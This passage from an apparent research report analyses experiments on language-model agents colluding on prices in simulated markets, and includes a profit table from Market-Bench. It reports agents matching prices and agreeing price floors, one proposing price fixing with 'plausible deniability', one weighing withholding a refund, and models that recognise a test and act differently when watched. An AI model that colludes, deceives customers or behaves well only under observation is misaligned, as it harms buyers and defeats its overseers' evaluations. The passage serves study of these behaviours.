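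When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, which may be right, because quick public matching can keep prices high without any agreement. In the vending-machine example, a seller that cuts its price to $2.14 earns $19.20 instead of $19.50 if the others match it before anyone has bought a drink, so it has no reason to cut.

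Identical prices alone don't prove that sellers are coordinating. If five sellers with a cost of 10 all charge 10.01, they are competing as hard as they can. If all five charge 15, they may be coordinating tacitly, or they may be copies of one model that each add 50% to the wholesale price. The last possibility is plausible because in another experiment in Anthropic's study, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model gave a branch of their code exactly the same name.

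Such similarity does not always help sellers. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

Hiding the listings board would help to show why the agents' prices matched. If the prices still matched, a shared habit would explain it. If they diverged, the agents must have been using the board. The researchers would also need to report how far prices were above the wholesale price, and to mix models from different companies.

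### Price floors in a double auction

In a double auction, sellers who want to raise prices face buyers who also make offers. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) studied language-model sellers in these markets in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. They define collusion as secretive cooperation that harms another party. They varied whether the sellers could communicate, which models ran them, and what pressure they were under.

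Direct communication between sellers increased collusion, and some models colluded more readily than others. Oversight and urgent demands from authority figures also affected how the sellers behaved. Agrawal and colleagues varied these conditions within one kind of market, so their experiment is better evidence about causes than a comparison of Arena games with different competitors.

The auction from the section on information helps show why messages matter. Its three buyers value one unit each at 90, 80 and 75, and its three sellers have costs of 20, 30 and 35. If everybody trades at 55, the sellers gain 35 + 25 + 20 = 80 in total. Suppose the sellers instead agree on a floor of 78. Only two buyers value a unit at 78 or more. If the two sellers with the lowest costs serve them at that price, they gain 58 + 48 = 106, while the third seller gains nothing. The buyers' total gain falls from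 80 to 14, and the combined gain of buyers and sellers falls by 40 because the third trade no longer happens.

The third seller therefore has good reason to break the agreement, since it can gain 40 by asking for 75 and selling to the remaining buyer. To prevent this, the others would have to pay it or take turns selling, which is much easier to arrange by message than through prices alone. In the Arena, by contrast, a common price can at least leave every machine with some customers.

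### Competing for stock as well as customers

Sellers in these pricing games can get as much stock as they need, but stock is scarce in *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026). Twenty retailers, each run by a different model, competed for six periods of two stages each.

1. **Buying stock.** The retailers bid for limited quantities of eight items. The highest bids above a reserve price win, and winners pay what they bid. The program rejects any set of bids that costs more than the agent has.
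2. **Selling it.** Each retailer sets its prices and writes a slogan of up to 25 words. A buyer notices only some retailers, and is more likely to notice those whose slogans resemble a hidden description of that buyer's tastes. The buyer then chooses the cheapest of them that has the item in stock.

Every retailer started with funds of 22,500 and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Agents could not bid more than they had, so only storage costs could push them below zero. Retailers that failed therefore typically stopped trading rather than going bankrupt. By the end, only about 40% of the retailers were still active.

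The table shows selected averages over ten runs. The fill rate is the share of the demand directed at a retailer that it could meet from its stock.

| Model | Profit | Profit as a share of revenue | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36,589 | 16.7% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26,104 | 19.0% | 19% |
| o3 | 13,368 | 9.7% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10,619 | 15.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 7,619 | 11.7% | 8% |
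| Phi-4 | 7,565 | 11.0% | 9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| ERNIE 4.5 21B | −58 | −0.4% | 1.5% |

The two Gemini models earned more than half of the 20 retailers' total profit. The median retailer earned about 1,650, or 7% of its starting money.

Differences in profit between the models were tied much more closely to buying stock than to advertising. Profit had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the fill rate (the share of demand a retailer met) and 0.16 with how well slogans matched buyers' tastes. Part of the first correlation is automatic, because a retailer with nothing to sell can't earn anything. Stock alone was also not enough, since o3 met more demand than any other model but kept less of its revenue as profit, probably because it bid too much for its goods.

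Some of the spread comes from how well the models followed the format, not from their economic judgement. Qwen3 30B earned nothing because it never produced a valid bid. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has 22,500 to spend and sensibly bids just one unit of money above each reserve price, but its bids add up to 22,545, so the program would reject them. Agents could correct such mistakes because each period had two rounds of bidding.

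Zheng and colleagues credit the leaders' success to their ability to reason before answering. The ranking can't establish this because the 20 models differ in many other ways, and o3, which also reasons, earned about a third as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The retailers also didn't compete against a program that followed a fixed rule, such as bidding one above the reserve price and adding a standard markup. Such a test would be useful because simple programs did well in *Cattle Trade* and in Shi and colleagues' vending-machine study. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking is of little use for judging current ones.

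The experiment contrasts with the pricing games because profit margins fell over time, as they should when sellers compete. The retailers could see one another's past prices but could not send messages. A price agreement would also have been hard to keep, because the game lasted only six periods and, by the approximate formula above, each of the twenty retailers would have had to value the next period at 95% or more of the current one. In a clear case of parallel behaviour, their slogans became more and more alike without any agreement on a common style.

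### Whether the prompt and the simulation explain the collusion

One objection to the Arena results is that the simulation almost encourages collusion. The prompt includes an instruction to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance, the program provides an email channel, and management never acts on a complaint. The customers are also simulated, and a model that identifies them as such may treat price fixing as part of the game, much as a person may bluff in a board game without being willing to deceive a business partner.

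Some of the models' reasoning supports this view. Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, noted that the simulation allowed messages about prices, and went ahead. Fable 5 considered withholding a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Other passages fit it less well. In one run Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later proposed it anyway as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

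*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Andon Labs' co-founder responded to the comparison with games by questioning whether models can reliably tell a simulation from reality. If they can't, a habit that is harmless in a test could carry over to a real business. The Arena can't show whether this would happen, because all its markets are simulated.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave better than it otherwise would. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude, describing it as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs notes that its refusals seemed to come from fear of the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. A model that expects evaluators to look for cartels has a reason to refuse that might not apply in an ordinary business. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals are encouraging, but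 they don't show what it would do if it believed nobody was watching.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort its profits. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the solo vending test and recalled details of the paper that describes it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. These suspicions were partly correct, since the test does include dishonest suppliers, but they made the model run its business worse. It placed only small orders, missed the bulk discounts and ranked twelfth.

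The prompt's instruction to maximise profit may make collusion attractive to some models, but it doesn't force a model to collude. GPT-5.5 had the same goal as Fable 5 in the same five games and never accepted an agreement.

Experiments that change one condition at a time tell more about causes:

- **Prompt.** Rewording the goal changed prices in Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's experiment, but the written bans on collusion described earlier did not reliably prevent it.
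- **Communication.** Messages increased collusion among Agrawal and colleagues' sellers, and they let Anthropic's agents agree on price floors within three rounds. Removing them did not stop Anthropic's agents from matching prices.
- **Oversight.** The penalties in *Institutional AI* sharply reduced severe collusion, and oversight also affected behaviour in Agrawal and colleagues' auctions.

This evidence partly supports the critics, because collusion depends heavily on the rules around the sellers. The rate of collusion in an unsupervised simulation is therefore not an estimate of the rate among real firms, which face regulators and lawsuits. But the evidence also suggests that a firm can't rely on a sentence in the prompt to keep its pricing agent within the law.

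Andon Labs could test this by rerunning the July market with the same three models and a management that sometimes acts against collusion. In the vending-machine example, a price agreement earns each operator $19.50 a day more than a price war would. If management detected the agreement on one day in ten, it would have to fine each operator at least $195 each time to remove the gain. With fines that large, a model that responds to payoffs should stop colluding. If a model still proposed a price floor on the first day, it would seem to be repeating a learned routine.
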